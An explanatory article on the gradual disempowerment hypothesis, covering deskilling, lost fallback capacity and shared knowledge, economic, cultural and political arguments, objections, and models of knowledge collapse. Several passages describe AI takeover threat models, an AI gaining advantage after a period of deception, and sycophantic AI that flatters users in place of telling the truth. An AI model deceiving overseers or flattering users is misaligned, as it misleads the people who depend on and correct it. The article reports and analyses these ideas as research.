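# Gradual disempowerment: how dependence on AI could erode human skill, understanding and cooperation

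## What gradual disempowerment means

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over their economies, cultures and governments by handing work and decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) bit by bit. This could happen even if each handover is sensible, and without a machine revolt or any single disaster. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named the hypothesis in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They observe that markets, states and cultures serve people tolerably well, partly because these institutions need people. Firms need workers and customers, for example, and states need taxpayers. The tendency of institutions to serve the people they depend on is called implicit alignment. If AI systems come to supply the labour and the thinking, institutions will need people less, and people may lose influence over them as a result.

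Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than today, while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet even their basic needs, although the economy around them looks rich. Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice, since growth figures and living standards could rise throughout.

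Most writing on catastrophic AI risk concerns sudden takeover or deliberate misuse rather than gradual disempowerment. In a sudden takeover, an AI system whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions acts abruptly to gain a decisive advantage, perhaps after a period of deception. In deliberate misuse, a person uses a working AI system to carry out an attack, such as a cyberattack or one with a new bioweapon. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts such dangers by who or what is mainly responsible, which is the human user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment. It classes gradual losses as "systemic" risks, which arise from the way AI fits into larger social systems and which no single actor intends. Because every AI system involved may do exactly what its owner asked, Kulveit and colleagues hold that making each system obey its designers would not be enough to prevent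 gradual disempowerment.

### A clinic that delegates one task after another

A hypothetical clinic with a dozen doctors begins by using software to write up consultations, send bills and book appointments. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* (2026), an article on AI and physicians, describes this work as repetitive and resource-intensive, and nobody at the clinic misses it. Next the clinic lets an AI system sort incoming patients by urgency, then give X-rays a first reading, then suggest treatments. All of these are existing uses of AI in medicine. They can free doctors' time and, in some settings, make diagnosis more accurate, and *Ontological deskilling* (2026) notes that even the literature on lost medical skill does not generally reject these benefits.

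Suppose that ten years later the manager wants to drop just the sorting system because it has become expensive. The receptionists who used to judge urgency have left, and the newer doctors have never worked without the system. The clinic has taken on more patients than its staff could sort by hand, and its budget depends on the faster pace. Neighbouring clinics use the same software, so patients would notice the slower service and go there. At each step the clinic compared one new tool with the way it worked at that moment and chose the tool, but nothing prompted it to compare the whole arrangement with how it had worked ten years earlier.

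Competition also increases dependence on AI. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that when early adopters succeed, their competitors adopt AI too. Problems may appear only later, when a board tries to overrule its AI system's advice and the share price falls, or when officials find they no longer understand a service well enough to change it. 80,000 Hours is "very uncertain" how likely such scenarios are.

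People can delegate all or part of a task or decision to an AI system without being disempowered. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish delegation from permanent disempowerment by whether people can recover control. People who delegate may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They are permanently disempowered only if these no longer offer a realistic way to regain control. By that test, the clinic is in an awkward position but still has its influence, because it could retrain staff over a year or two, change supplier, or lobby for different rules. The hypothesis concerns a world in which most institutions have made the same choices and have all lost such options together.

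*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, uses the term situational disempowerment for cases in which a single user is affected, for example when relying on a chatbot distorts their picture of reality or leads them to value judgements that are not really their own. Deference alone does not count, since someone who takes good advice from a chatbot about a tax form has lost nothing that matters. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that the study treats as a more permanent and structural form of disempowerment, in which people have fewer actions open to them whatever they believe.

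### Four things that people can lose

Discussions of dependence on AI often run together losses that need separate evidence and separate remedies.

Personal skill is what a person can do unaided. A radiologist who has relied on software for years may read X-rays less well without it. The clinic may still be safe if two colleagues have kept practicing reading X-rays unaided.

Fallback capacity consists of the people, knowledge and procedures that let an organisation carry on when an automated system is unavailable. An organisation can lose this capacity even if every individual stays skilled. For example, all twelve doctors at a clinic may be able to take a history and write it down, but when the system fails, the clinic has no printed list of appointments, no paper forms and only half the staff it needs.

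Shared knowledge is the understanding that a society or profession builds up and passes on. Doctors could stay competent in today's medicine, and clinics could rehearse for breakdowns, but shared knowledge would stop growing if fewer people wrote up odd cases or disputed received opinion because a machine already gave a good enough answer. Skill can also disappear while shared knowledge remains, as when a method survives in textbooks long after the last person able to carry it out has retired.

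Influence over institutions is people's ability to change what their governments, employers and markets do. Skilled doctors in a well-prepared clinic have little influence if an insurer's software determines which treatments to pay for and they can't reach anyone who can change the rules. People can also give up a skill without losing influence. Calculators took over arithmetic, but their users still had to understand what the sums were for.

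Strictly, gradual disempowerment is the loss of influence. Losses of skill, understanding and cooperation matter because they could make lost influence harder to win back. For example, a town that wants to run its own services again needs people who know how. But people can lose skill without losing influence, or influence without losing skill, so proof that students write worse essays after using a chatbot would not show that citizens are losing control of the state.

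### Terms for what happens to the user

Some effects of automation occur while people are using it. Automation bias means giving a machine's advice more weight than it deserves. A doctor shows this bias by dropping a correct diagnosis when the software suggests a wrong one, or by overlooking a fracture because the software did not flag it. Automation complacency means becoming less watchful over a system that usually works. A pharmacist who checked every automated dose in the first month may check one in twenty after a year without errors.

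Cognitive offloading is the use of an outside aid for mental work such as remembering, calculating or planning. A shopping list is a harmless example. Offloading becomes a concern when it removes the practice people need to maintain an ability.

Other effects build up over months or years. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. For example, a driver who knew the city's streets follows satellite navigation for five years and can no longer find the way without it. Never-skilling is a newcomer's failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the practice tasks, as with a driver who has used navigation from the first day and never learned the streets. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026), a review, credits the physicians Berzin and Topol with introducing both terms and a third, mis-skilling, which means learning something wrong from faulty machine output.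 A refresher course may restore a skill that has faded, but someone who never had it needs the original training.

"Deskilling" also has a second sense, which causes confusion. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) begins by defining it as a reduction in the level of skill needed to perform a task. A job can become easier in this way while the people who do it remain as skilled as before. From here on, "deskilling" means a person's loss of skill.

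Enfeeblement is the general decline of human abilities and know-how that happens because machines do the work that used to exercise them. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user rather than give accurate answers or good advice, as when a chatbot praises a business plan that will plainly fail.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Engineers met these problems long before chatbots. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described them in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on automated industrial plants with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge observed that a designer who tries to remove the unreliable human from a system still leaves that human the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator must watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong, and this work becomes harder once automation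 has removed the easy parts of the job.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. An experienced operator who has only watched the process for a long time may perform like an inexperienced one. Operators also have to take over when something is already wrong, which demands more than average ability. Operators of manual plants used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for this.

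Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when little happened on it. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A person also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time when the computer decides faster, and on more factors, than the person can.

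Two of the ironies bear directly on gradual disempowerment. First, Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. This problem is now called never-skilling. Second, the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest spending on human training, because ordinary work gives operators no practice. A budget committee would find that spending hard to accept because the training would so rarely be used. Bainbridge suggested a short spell of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator.

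Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is an argument based on earlier studies, and it concerns operators who must act within seconds or minutes. Much office work leaves more time to recover. Still, in "Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years", Strauch credited Bainbridge with foreseeing problems that later led to incidents and accidents.

### How the idea developed

Two worries feed into the present hypothesis, one about what people can do and one about what they control.

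The worry that AI could erode human ability entered the AI safety literature with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). It warned of "human enfeeblement", in which a civilisation no longer knows how to maintain itself and its members become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, made enfeeblement a category of risk, covering scenarios in which people become physically or mentally weaker through assistance or interference from AI systems. They listed it among social conditions that make other disasters more likely, not as a direct route to extinction, since weakened people and institutions might mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations. They proposed agreed measures of attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and interpersonal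 skill, so that a widespread decline would be noticed. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, argues on philosophical grounds, without new data, that the graver loss would be in people's capacity to care about things and to coordinate by making requests and promises, holding one another to account, and repairing what breaks down.

The best-known early statement of the worry about control is Christiano's blog post *What failure looks like* (March 2019). Christiano argued that machine learning will widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and the goals people actually have. For example, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, and increasing wealth on paper is easier than increasing real control over resources. Society would pursue the measurable versions ever more effectively, and there might be no "discrete point"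 at which everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Only the first half of the post anticipates gradual disempowerment, since the second half describes a sudden breakdown caused by influence-seeking AI systems. Christiano added in the comments that the slow phase might look brief to an onlooker, with a machine takeover perhaps a year later, which would make gradual and sudden loss stages of one process.

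Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes two hypotheses. The "decisive" hypothesis concerns abrupt, large-scale events. The "accumulative" hypothesis holds that many smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance and lost jobs, interact and weaken a society's resilience until a modest shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kulveit and colleagues (January 2025) also describe a gradual process, but one that need not end in collapse. In their account, institutions may run smoothly throughout and yet stop answering to people.

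Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask why people would not notice and stop the process. They answer that firms profiting from AI would use their growing wealth to sway policy and opinion. They say much less about when resistance succeeds, and Jedlička is right that there are many historical cases of it.

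### What different kinds of evidence can show

In May 2026, 45.2% of employed US adults used generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) for their jobs, but this use made up only 6.3% of total working hours, according to a national survey (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). In China, more than 700 million people, over half the population, used it by mid-2026, according to official figures (People's Daily, 2026, *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人*).

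Widespread use of AI does not by itself show that any of the four losses has occurred. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step from delegation to disempowerment needs its own support, and the available kinds of evidence suit different steps.

Theory, including mathematical models, can show that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions and which of those assumptions it depends on, but not whether the assumptions are true.

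Experiments provide the strongest evidence of cause. If researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, a difference between the groups that is too large for chance is probably due to the AI. But most experiments are short and cover only a few tasks, so they provide little evidence about the effects of a decade of use, and researchers cannot randomly assign a whole society.

Field records, such as hospital statistics or employment data, cover real work over longer periods. But it is hard to isolate the effect of AI in them, because people who adopt AI differ from those who do not, and other things change in the same years.

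Surveys record what people do, feel and believe. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which frequent users of AI said they spent less time searching and writing, while most noticed no change in mental effort. These answers are good evidence of the users' experience but poor evidence of their skills, because people can lose an ability without noticing until they need it.

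Case reports, such as the investigation of a single crash or system failure, can prove that something is possible and show in detail how it happened, but not how common it is. Investigators study the day the operator failed to take over, and rarely the thousands of days when nothing went wrong.

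## The theoretical argument about the economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues base their case on six claims of different kinds, so good evidence for one may not support another.

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this. This is an empirical claim about the past and present.
2. Two things keep these systems in line: deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought. This is also empirical, but hard to test, because no society has ever managed without human labour.
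3. If the systems rely less on people, both safeguards will weaken and the systems will drift away from what people want. This is a prediction about cause and effect.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively. Anyone can observe such rewards today, as when a factory saves money by polluting a river. The rest is prediction.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse. This is empirical and easy to illustrate, since rich companies have long influenced governments.
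6. If the systems drift together, people will become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to stay alive. This is the conclusion. Kulveit and colleagues call the outcome an existential catastrophe, which adds a value judgement.

80,000 Hours defends the modest opening claim by pointing to longer lives, greater wealth and a larger population, but concedes that societies also produce wars and pollution.

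The conclusion rests on three assumptions in addition to the five claims before it. The first, which the list includes only as a supposition, is that AI will become good and cheap enough to replace people in nearly all the roles that give them leverage. The second is that voting and other deliberate controls will be too weak to make up for the lost dependence on people. The third is that the loss will be permanent, though Sienicki and Sienicki stress that dependence on AI need not lead to a permanent loss. Critics have mostly attacked these three assumptions.

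### Wages, spending and competition

Most households live on wages, and firms compete for that money by making what households want. People therefore influence the economy in two ways, as workers whom employers need and as customers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people's influence as customers depends on their influence as workers. A firm that replaces a worker with an AI system also removes the wage that the worker would have spent.

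Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year, of which 60 go to workers and 40 to the owners of capital, meaning land, machines and shares. AI then takes over all the work, and income grows to 500. The government taxes the owners and pays the former workers 60, as much as they earned before. If prices hold, they can buy as much as before, but their share of all income has fallen from 60% to 12%. Firms will mostly serve other demand, perhaps for chips, power stations and whatever a few owners want, so the former workers are relatively disempowered. If AI's use of land and energy then raises food and housing prices, 60 may no longer cover the basics, and the former workers become absolutely disempowered.

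Competition pushes firms to replace people with AI even if their managers would prefer to keep them. A human expert takes years to train, whereas a firm can run another copy of an AI system for the price of the computing power. Competition also pushes firms to let AI make decisions. If an AI system plans delivery routes in a second, a haulage company that waits for a manager to approve each plan will deliver later than its rivals. In the conference version of their paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues predict that decision-makers who resist will eventually lose their place to those who do not. The speed of this change must depend on the industry, since a hospital with no competitor nearby and a strict licensing authority can keep its people for longer than a haulage company can.

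Another mechanism, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, can begin before AI is able to do the work. A law firm that expects AI to draft contracts in five years has little reason to train junior lawyers now, and school leavers have less reason to spend years qualifying as lawyers. If the forecast is wrong, the firm will be short of lawyers, and buying a mediocre AI system may then be its best option, so the expectation partly fulfils itself. This effect could show up in hiring and enrolment records before evidence appears for most other parts of the argument.

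People may lose out to other people who use AI before they compete with AI directly. *Who's in Charge?* describes a stage in which teams of people and AI systems outperform people working alone. If the people in those teams let the AI shape the values expressed in their work, important work could drift away from human values even while people still held every job. For example, a newspaper might keep all its editors while its articles came to reflect the judgement of the AI that drafts them.

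The economist Tyler Cowen rejects the premise that AI will replace human labour on this scale. Fortune (2026) reported him telling a conference in New York that AI "will not bring mass unemployment" but will change most jobs. If he is right, firms and governments will go on needing workers, contrary to the argument's assumption. However, a forecast in a speech is weak evidence about the long run, and high employment alone would not preserve workers' leverage, because people have little bargaining power if an AI system could easily replace them.

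### Ideas that no longer need people

In their argument about culture, Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, habits and stories as things that spread, change and compete, much as living things do. Until now, all of them have needed human hosts to remember, practise and pass them on, so an idea that ruined its hosts tended to die out. The Shakers, a Christian sect that gave up sex and so had no children, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost vanished. But this limit has always been loose. A practice can harm huge numbers of people and still leave enough of them alive and working to continue it, as slavery did for thousands of years.

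AI could loosen the limit further. AI systems can write stories and arguments, choose which ones people see, and learn from one another's output, so an idea could spread among them regardless of its effect on people. If machines did the work, a society that adopted a harmful doctrine would also no longer lose production as a result. Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups, finds this point persuasive in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a post that is otherwise critical of the argument. AI could also produce new kinds of addictive entertainment faster than people can recognise that they are addictive and develop habits to protect themselves, which may take years.

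Davidson doubts that culture would become harmful to people while human customers still control demand, even if AI dominates supply. People who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were doing well. In a comment under the post, Kulveit replied that this takes people's preferences as given, when culture largely creates them. A company that produces most of what people read and watch can change what they want to buy.

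Another commenter was more hopeful. They argued that the French court read Voltaire, even though he was hostile to it, because nobody on its own side was as witty. AI would make witty writing easy to produce, so a group with 1% of the resources might still make material as engaging as everyone else's. This helps only if platforms show people that material and people choose it.

The argument about culture is the hardest of the three to test. The comparison with biology makes it plausible that human survival has constrained culture, but it doesn't show how tightly, so it is difficult to say how much would change if the constraint went away.

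### Taxes, soldiers and officials

Governments need their citizens for money, force and administration. They tax wages and purchases. They rely on soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, and on officials, who can delay an order, leak it or resign. Strikes and mass protests work partly because they withdraw something the government needs. Elections are designed to give citizens control, but a government thinking of ignoring a result also has to consider whether it would lose tax revenue or the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials.

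AI could make the state less dependent on its citizens' work and taxes. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages, automated surveillance and weapons could replace many police officers and soldiers, and software could replace clerks. None of this requires a change to the constitution. Legislators would still vote, but they might rely on AI systems to draft, interpret and carry out laws. In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, formal authority could remain after effective influence had gone.

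Kulveit and colleagues support this part of the argument with a comparison to rentier states, which live mainly on income from a natural resource such as oil and depend little on taxing their people's work. The comparison comes close to a real test of implicit alignment. If governments serve people because they need them, those that need people less should serve them less.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes a stronger version of the comparison, claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are rich by world standards and spend heavily on citizens' health care, schooling and public-sector jobs. But both are monarchies whose citizens cannot vote their rulers out, so they are better examples of relative than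 absolute disempowerment.

It is also unclear how far oil is to blame. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Venezuela held competitive elections for decades while it exported oil. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on resources did not make them more authoritarian. A government's habits and institutions when the money arrives seem to matter a great deal, which is encouraging for countries that are already democratic.

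AI could, however, replace more of what a state needs from its citizens than oil does. Oil replaces tax revenue and little else. Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, courts and army, and they still pay tax on their wages. Even the Gulf monarchies, which employ millions of foreign workers, need loyal soldiers and have reason to keep the public content. A government with capable AI might need neither loyal soldiers nor a contented public. Rentier states show that a government can function for a long time with little input from its citizens, but not that a government which already answers to voters would stop doing so.

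### Mutual reinforcement and shifted burdens

At present, people can often use one system to correct another. Voters press a government to break up a monopoly, or newspapers expose a corrupt minister. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this becomes harder if the economy, culture and the state all come to depend less on people at the same time, because each can then make the others worse. Suppose an AI company grows rich by replacing workers and spends some of the money on lobbying and on media that present the change as normal. The government relaxes its employment rules, the company replaces more workers, and it has more to spend on the next round, even if nobody involved wants people to lose influence.

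In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), Cowen first responded that AI systems are unlikely to collude against people. American and Chinese systems, for example, would probably check each other. But the argument does not depend on collusion, because rivalry between firms and between countries pushes them to replace people, and AI systems that check each other would not necessarily protect anyone else. Cowen also asked when humans were ever in control. This is a better objection, since nobody controls a whole economy or culture, but the argument requires only that outcomes have so far depended on what large numbers of people would work for, buy and tolerate.

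Because the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another, an obvious remedy for one can put more strain on another. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden and give redistribution as an example. If AI replaces most workers, a government can tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. This makes up for lost wages, but citizens then depend on the government for their living, while the government no longer depends on their work for its revenue. Their influence, which used to come from wages, unions and consumer spending, now depends almost entirely on the government's continued willingness to pay.

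To reduce this dependence, Davidson proposes that the government give everyone a sum from taxes on AI, require them by law to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have their own income without needing new payments every year. Kulveit answers that property rights also depend on a state that enforces them, so people would still depend on the state more than before. Davidson replies that people already depend on the state in this way, since a government could confiscate their wages and savings today.

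A government could confiscate workers' earnings today, but it would lose much more than if it confiscated the shares of people who do no work. Workers who lost their earnings would stop working and the tax base would collapse, whereas taking the shares would reduce production very little. Davidson's scheme would make people's income steadier, but it would not restore the government's reason to protect that income.

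### Would property and votes be enough?

Davidson's main objection is that humanity would not necessarily lose its economic power if AI replaced all labour. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the law allowed AI systems to earn wages, their makers could produce more copies until competition pushed those wages down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50% and give the money to people. Owners would not need to understand the new economy, because they could have AI systems invest for them.

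Kulveit and colleagues doubt that today's owners would keep their share. They cite an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge on how hard it is to own a representative share of an economy during radical technological change. The companies that grow fastest may not exist yet, or may not sell shares to the public. A commenter who answered Davidson on Kulveit's behalf in 2025 noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI adviser was.

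David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave a historical example in an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth it created. Many aristocratic families still stayed rich for generations while industrialists overtook them, so the example better supports the claim that a group can lose its share of wealth than the claim that it will be ruined.

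Duvenaud and Kulveit make a similar point about monarchs: British tax officials still collect revenue in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. A commenter on Davidson's post objected that the history of the monarchy looks more like a series of takeovers than gradual disempowerment, since Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament and James II was deposed. The commenter is right about how kings lost their power, but the example still shows that a title can outlast the power that once came with it, which is a reason not to rely on formal rights alone.

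If Davidson is right about capital, the conclusion does not hold for humanity as a whole, because some people would keep their influence. It could still hold for people who own little and live on their wages. Davidson accepts this and expects "significant concentration of economic power among humans". The remaining disagreement is whether the few who stay powerful would eventually lose control too, which may matter little to everyone else.

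The objection about votes would damage the argument more if it succeeded. If citizens can control a government through elections alone, the prediction that people lose control of institutions that depend on them less is false for the state, and people could use the state to repair the economy. Norway is some evidence for this. But Davidson argues that presidents, senior officials and others who formally run the state would keep their power, while citizens might lose theirs once their labour no longer mattered.

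### Would loyal AI protect people?

Another objection assumes AI that reliably does what its users want. Such AI would warn people who were losing influence and help them keep it. Davidson applies this to the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the largest AI companies. These few dozen people deal with one another repeatedly and would have truthful AI advisers of superhuman ability. Davidson finds it hard to see why they would compete so fiercely that they all lost control. In self-described rough notes, Davidson estimates that the disempowerment of all humans despite reliable AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

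Kulveit replies by asking whom the AI would be loyal to. Companies and governments will deploy most of the powerful systems and will want them to serve the institution. If a government's AI systems are loyal to the state in general, officials will increasingly approve decisions that they did not make and could not easily change. If the systems are loyal to the president personally, the country has the means for a dictatorship. Kulveit also thinks Davidson overestimates how much individuals control large institutions, since a chief executive or prime minister often serves the organisation as much as directs it. Davidson responds that people in such positions would see the problem coming and adjust the AI system's goals.

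Davidson also tried to build the best case against this optimism. In that scenario, about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries compete. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering systems that tell uncomfortable truths, and eventually deceive themselves about this. Leaders who see the danger cannot make a deal, because neither side will let the other's AI inspect its own AI closely enough to verify a promise. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than expected but still unlikely, because AI systems must be truthful wherever customers can check the answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to other questions.

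If the objection holds, two of the six claims fail. Institutions could rely less on people without escaping their control, because AI representatives would bargain and complain on people's behalf. AI would also be less likely to pursue harmful rewards, since its users could tell it to stop. Much depends, then, on what "loyal" means. Kulveit means a system that does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts tolerably well. Davidson thinks even this degree of loyalty would make gradual disempowerment a much smaller worry than AI that seeks power. But a system can follow a company's instructions perfectly and do nothing to protect the company's former employees.

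Some people would welcome a world run by AI. Davidson argues that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to better-motivated systems could be a serious mistake. 80,000 Hours accepts that people might flourish in a society controlled by benevolent AI. Someone who holds this view could accept the first five claims and reject only the judgement that the result is a catastrophe. The facts alone cannot settle whether it is one, because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, the answer depends partly on which kinds of influence people think matter.

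### Public resistance

Jedlička objects that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out how people would respond. People interpret new technology, form groups and fight over it. The Luddites broke textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were. Jedlička imagines two opposing blocs, people who depend on the AI industry for their living and people it has pushed aside. Countries would also take different paths, which makes a uniform worldwide slide less likely.

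Some resistance has already begun. Jedlička points to hunger strikes against the development of the most advanced AI, attempts to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data, and union bargaining and strikes in creative industries. Jedlička concedes these protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, but expects they could grow if combined with other grievances, such as surveillance and censorship.

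Kulveit and colleagues expect opposition to AI to weaken later, when strikes cost employers little and AI gives governments more power to watch and persuade their citizens. Today's protests cannot test that prediction, because people still have most of their leverage. The screenwriters' strike of 2023, for example, won limits on the use of AI, but it would have had much less force if Hollywood studios had no longer needed writers.

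If Jedlička is right, the claim about mutual reinforcement is incomplete, because the same connections that spread a problem can also spread a correction. For example, an angry public can elect a government that restrains companies. The conclusion would then describe one of several possible futures. The claims about why institutions serve people would still hold, and acting late would still be dangerous. Jedlička warns that a failed revolt can strengthen the order it was meant to overturn, and accepts that people could still lose control permanently.

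## Mathematical models of lost skill and lost knowledge

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of influence to reinforce one another, while Jedlička expects people to push back. Verbal arguments alone cannot show how strong either effect would be, or when a slow decline would become a collapse. Two papers from early 2026 model parts of the problem mathematically. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models the loss of shared knowledge, and *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models the loss of personal skill. Neither models people's influence over institutions, so their results bear mainly on how hard it would be to regain lost influence.

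### How good advice could thin out shared knowledge

A doctor who works out why a patient has a strange rash also learns a little about the disease in general, which may reach other doctors through a case report or a conversation. Acemoglu and colleagues build their model on this by-product. In the model, effort gives a person a private signal about their own case and gives the community a "thin" public signal that adds to its general knowledge. People make the effort for the private signal, because one person's addition to general knowledge is too small to affect them. If an AI system supplies the diagnosis, the doctor has less reason to investigate, and the community loses the public signal.

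Each person in the model makes two predictions, one about a fact that matters to everybody and one about their own case. X is the precision of the community's general knowledge, and Y is the precision of what the person knows about their own case. Higher precision means smaller errors. P(X) and P(Y) are the chances that each prediction comes close enough to be useful. With the paper's notation slightly simplified, a person who makes effort e expects this payoff:

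payoff = v·P(X) + w·P(X)·P(Y) − e^c/c

The first term is the value of general knowledge by itself, as when a well-trained doctor gives basic treatment without a careful examination. The second is the extra value of getting both predictions right. The third is the burden of effort, which grows faster when c is larger. P(Y) never appears alone, because Acemoglu and colleagues assume that facts about one's own case are worthless without the general knowledge to interpret them.

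Effort and AI advice both raise Y, and each further gain in Y is worth less than the last, so accurate AI advice makes effort less worthwhile. General knowledge makes effort more worthwhile, because P(X) multiplies P(Y). For example, a doctor who understands the disease benefits more from examining the patient.

General knowledge changes from one generation to the next according to this rule, which economists call a law of motion:

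1/X(next) = 1/(X + λE) + Σ²

E is the community's total effort, λ is the amount of general knowledge each unit of effort yields, and Σ² measures how much the world changes between generations. Knowledge loses its value in this model because new diseases, drugs and financial products make it out of date, not because anyone forgets it.

Suppose Σ² is 0.1, the stock X is 5, and effort adds another 5. The next generation has 1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 5, so the stock holds steady. If AI halves people's effort, the stock drops to about 4.3 in the next generation and would eventually settle at 3.9 if effort fell no further. But a smaller stock also makes effort less rewarding, so people cut back again and the stock settles lower, in some cases at zero.

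Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce this to δG = λe(a,G). Here G is the stock of general knowledge, δ is the share lost each period, and λe(a,G) is the knowledge added by people's effort e, which depends on the AI's accuracy a and on G. The stock is steady when effort replaces what is lost, so if more accurate AI lowers effort, people can sustain less knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi call the equation a heuristic, and the precise conditions for a collapse come from the full model.

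### When a decline becomes a collapse

Those conditions depend mostly on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which people cut their effort when the return to it falls by 1%. In the model it equals 1/(c − 1).

If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge settles at the same positive level from any starting point above zero, and more accurate AI gradually lowers that level. If the elasticity is above 4 and the AI is not too accurate, general knowledge has two stable levels, one high and one zero. A community that starts below a tipping point between them drifts down to zero. As AI becomes more accurate, the high level falls and the tipping point rises until the two meet. Beyond that accuracy, every community ends with no general knowledge, whatever its starting level.

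The number 4 comes from comparing the effort a community needs to maintain its general knowledge (X) with the effort people choose when little of that knowledge is left. If X falls to a tenth of an already low level, the effort needed falls to about a hundredth. With an elasticity of 6, the effort people choose falls to about a thousandth, which is too little. With an elasticity of 2, it falls only to about a tenth, which is more than enough.

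An elasticity of 4 is a strong response, meaning that people would cut their effort to a sixteenth if the return to it halved. Kallel and El Louadi point out that Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure the elasticity, and expect it to vary a great deal between fields. Licences, legal liability and reputation give doctors and engineers reasons to keep up their effort that a programmer who answers strangers' questions in the evenings does not have.

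Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring it by comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different dates and counting what the members share publicly, such as documentation and worked solutions. The researchers would have to establish that people had stopped sharing their reasoning and had not just moved it to private chats. The same doubt applies to the fall in questions on Stack Overflow, a public help site for programmers. Even a careful study of this kind would measure how contributions respond to AI adoption, not how effort responds to its own return, which is what the threshold of 4 concerns. Nobody can yet say whether any profession is in the range where a sudden collapse is possible.

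### Why more accurate AI could leave people worse off

In the model, the first improvements in AI advice help the most. Raising Y from 1 to 4 lifts the chance of a good prediction about one's own case from 68% to 95%, but raising it from 4 to 9 adds less than five points. Each further loss of general knowledge, by contrast, does more harm than the one before. If, to use invented figures, better AI raises Y from 4 to 9 but eventually lowers X from 4 to 1, the chance of getting both predictions right falls from 91% to 68%.

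Acemoglu and colleagues prove, under a mild technical condition, that long-run welfare rises with AI accuracy up to a peak and then falls. This holds even when the elasticity of effort is below 4, although the decline is then gradual. In the full model, welfare falls towards zero at any elasticity as accuracy grows without limit. Kallel and El Louadi are therefore too reassuring when they write that the best accuracy lies at or near the technical limit if effort is unresponsive.

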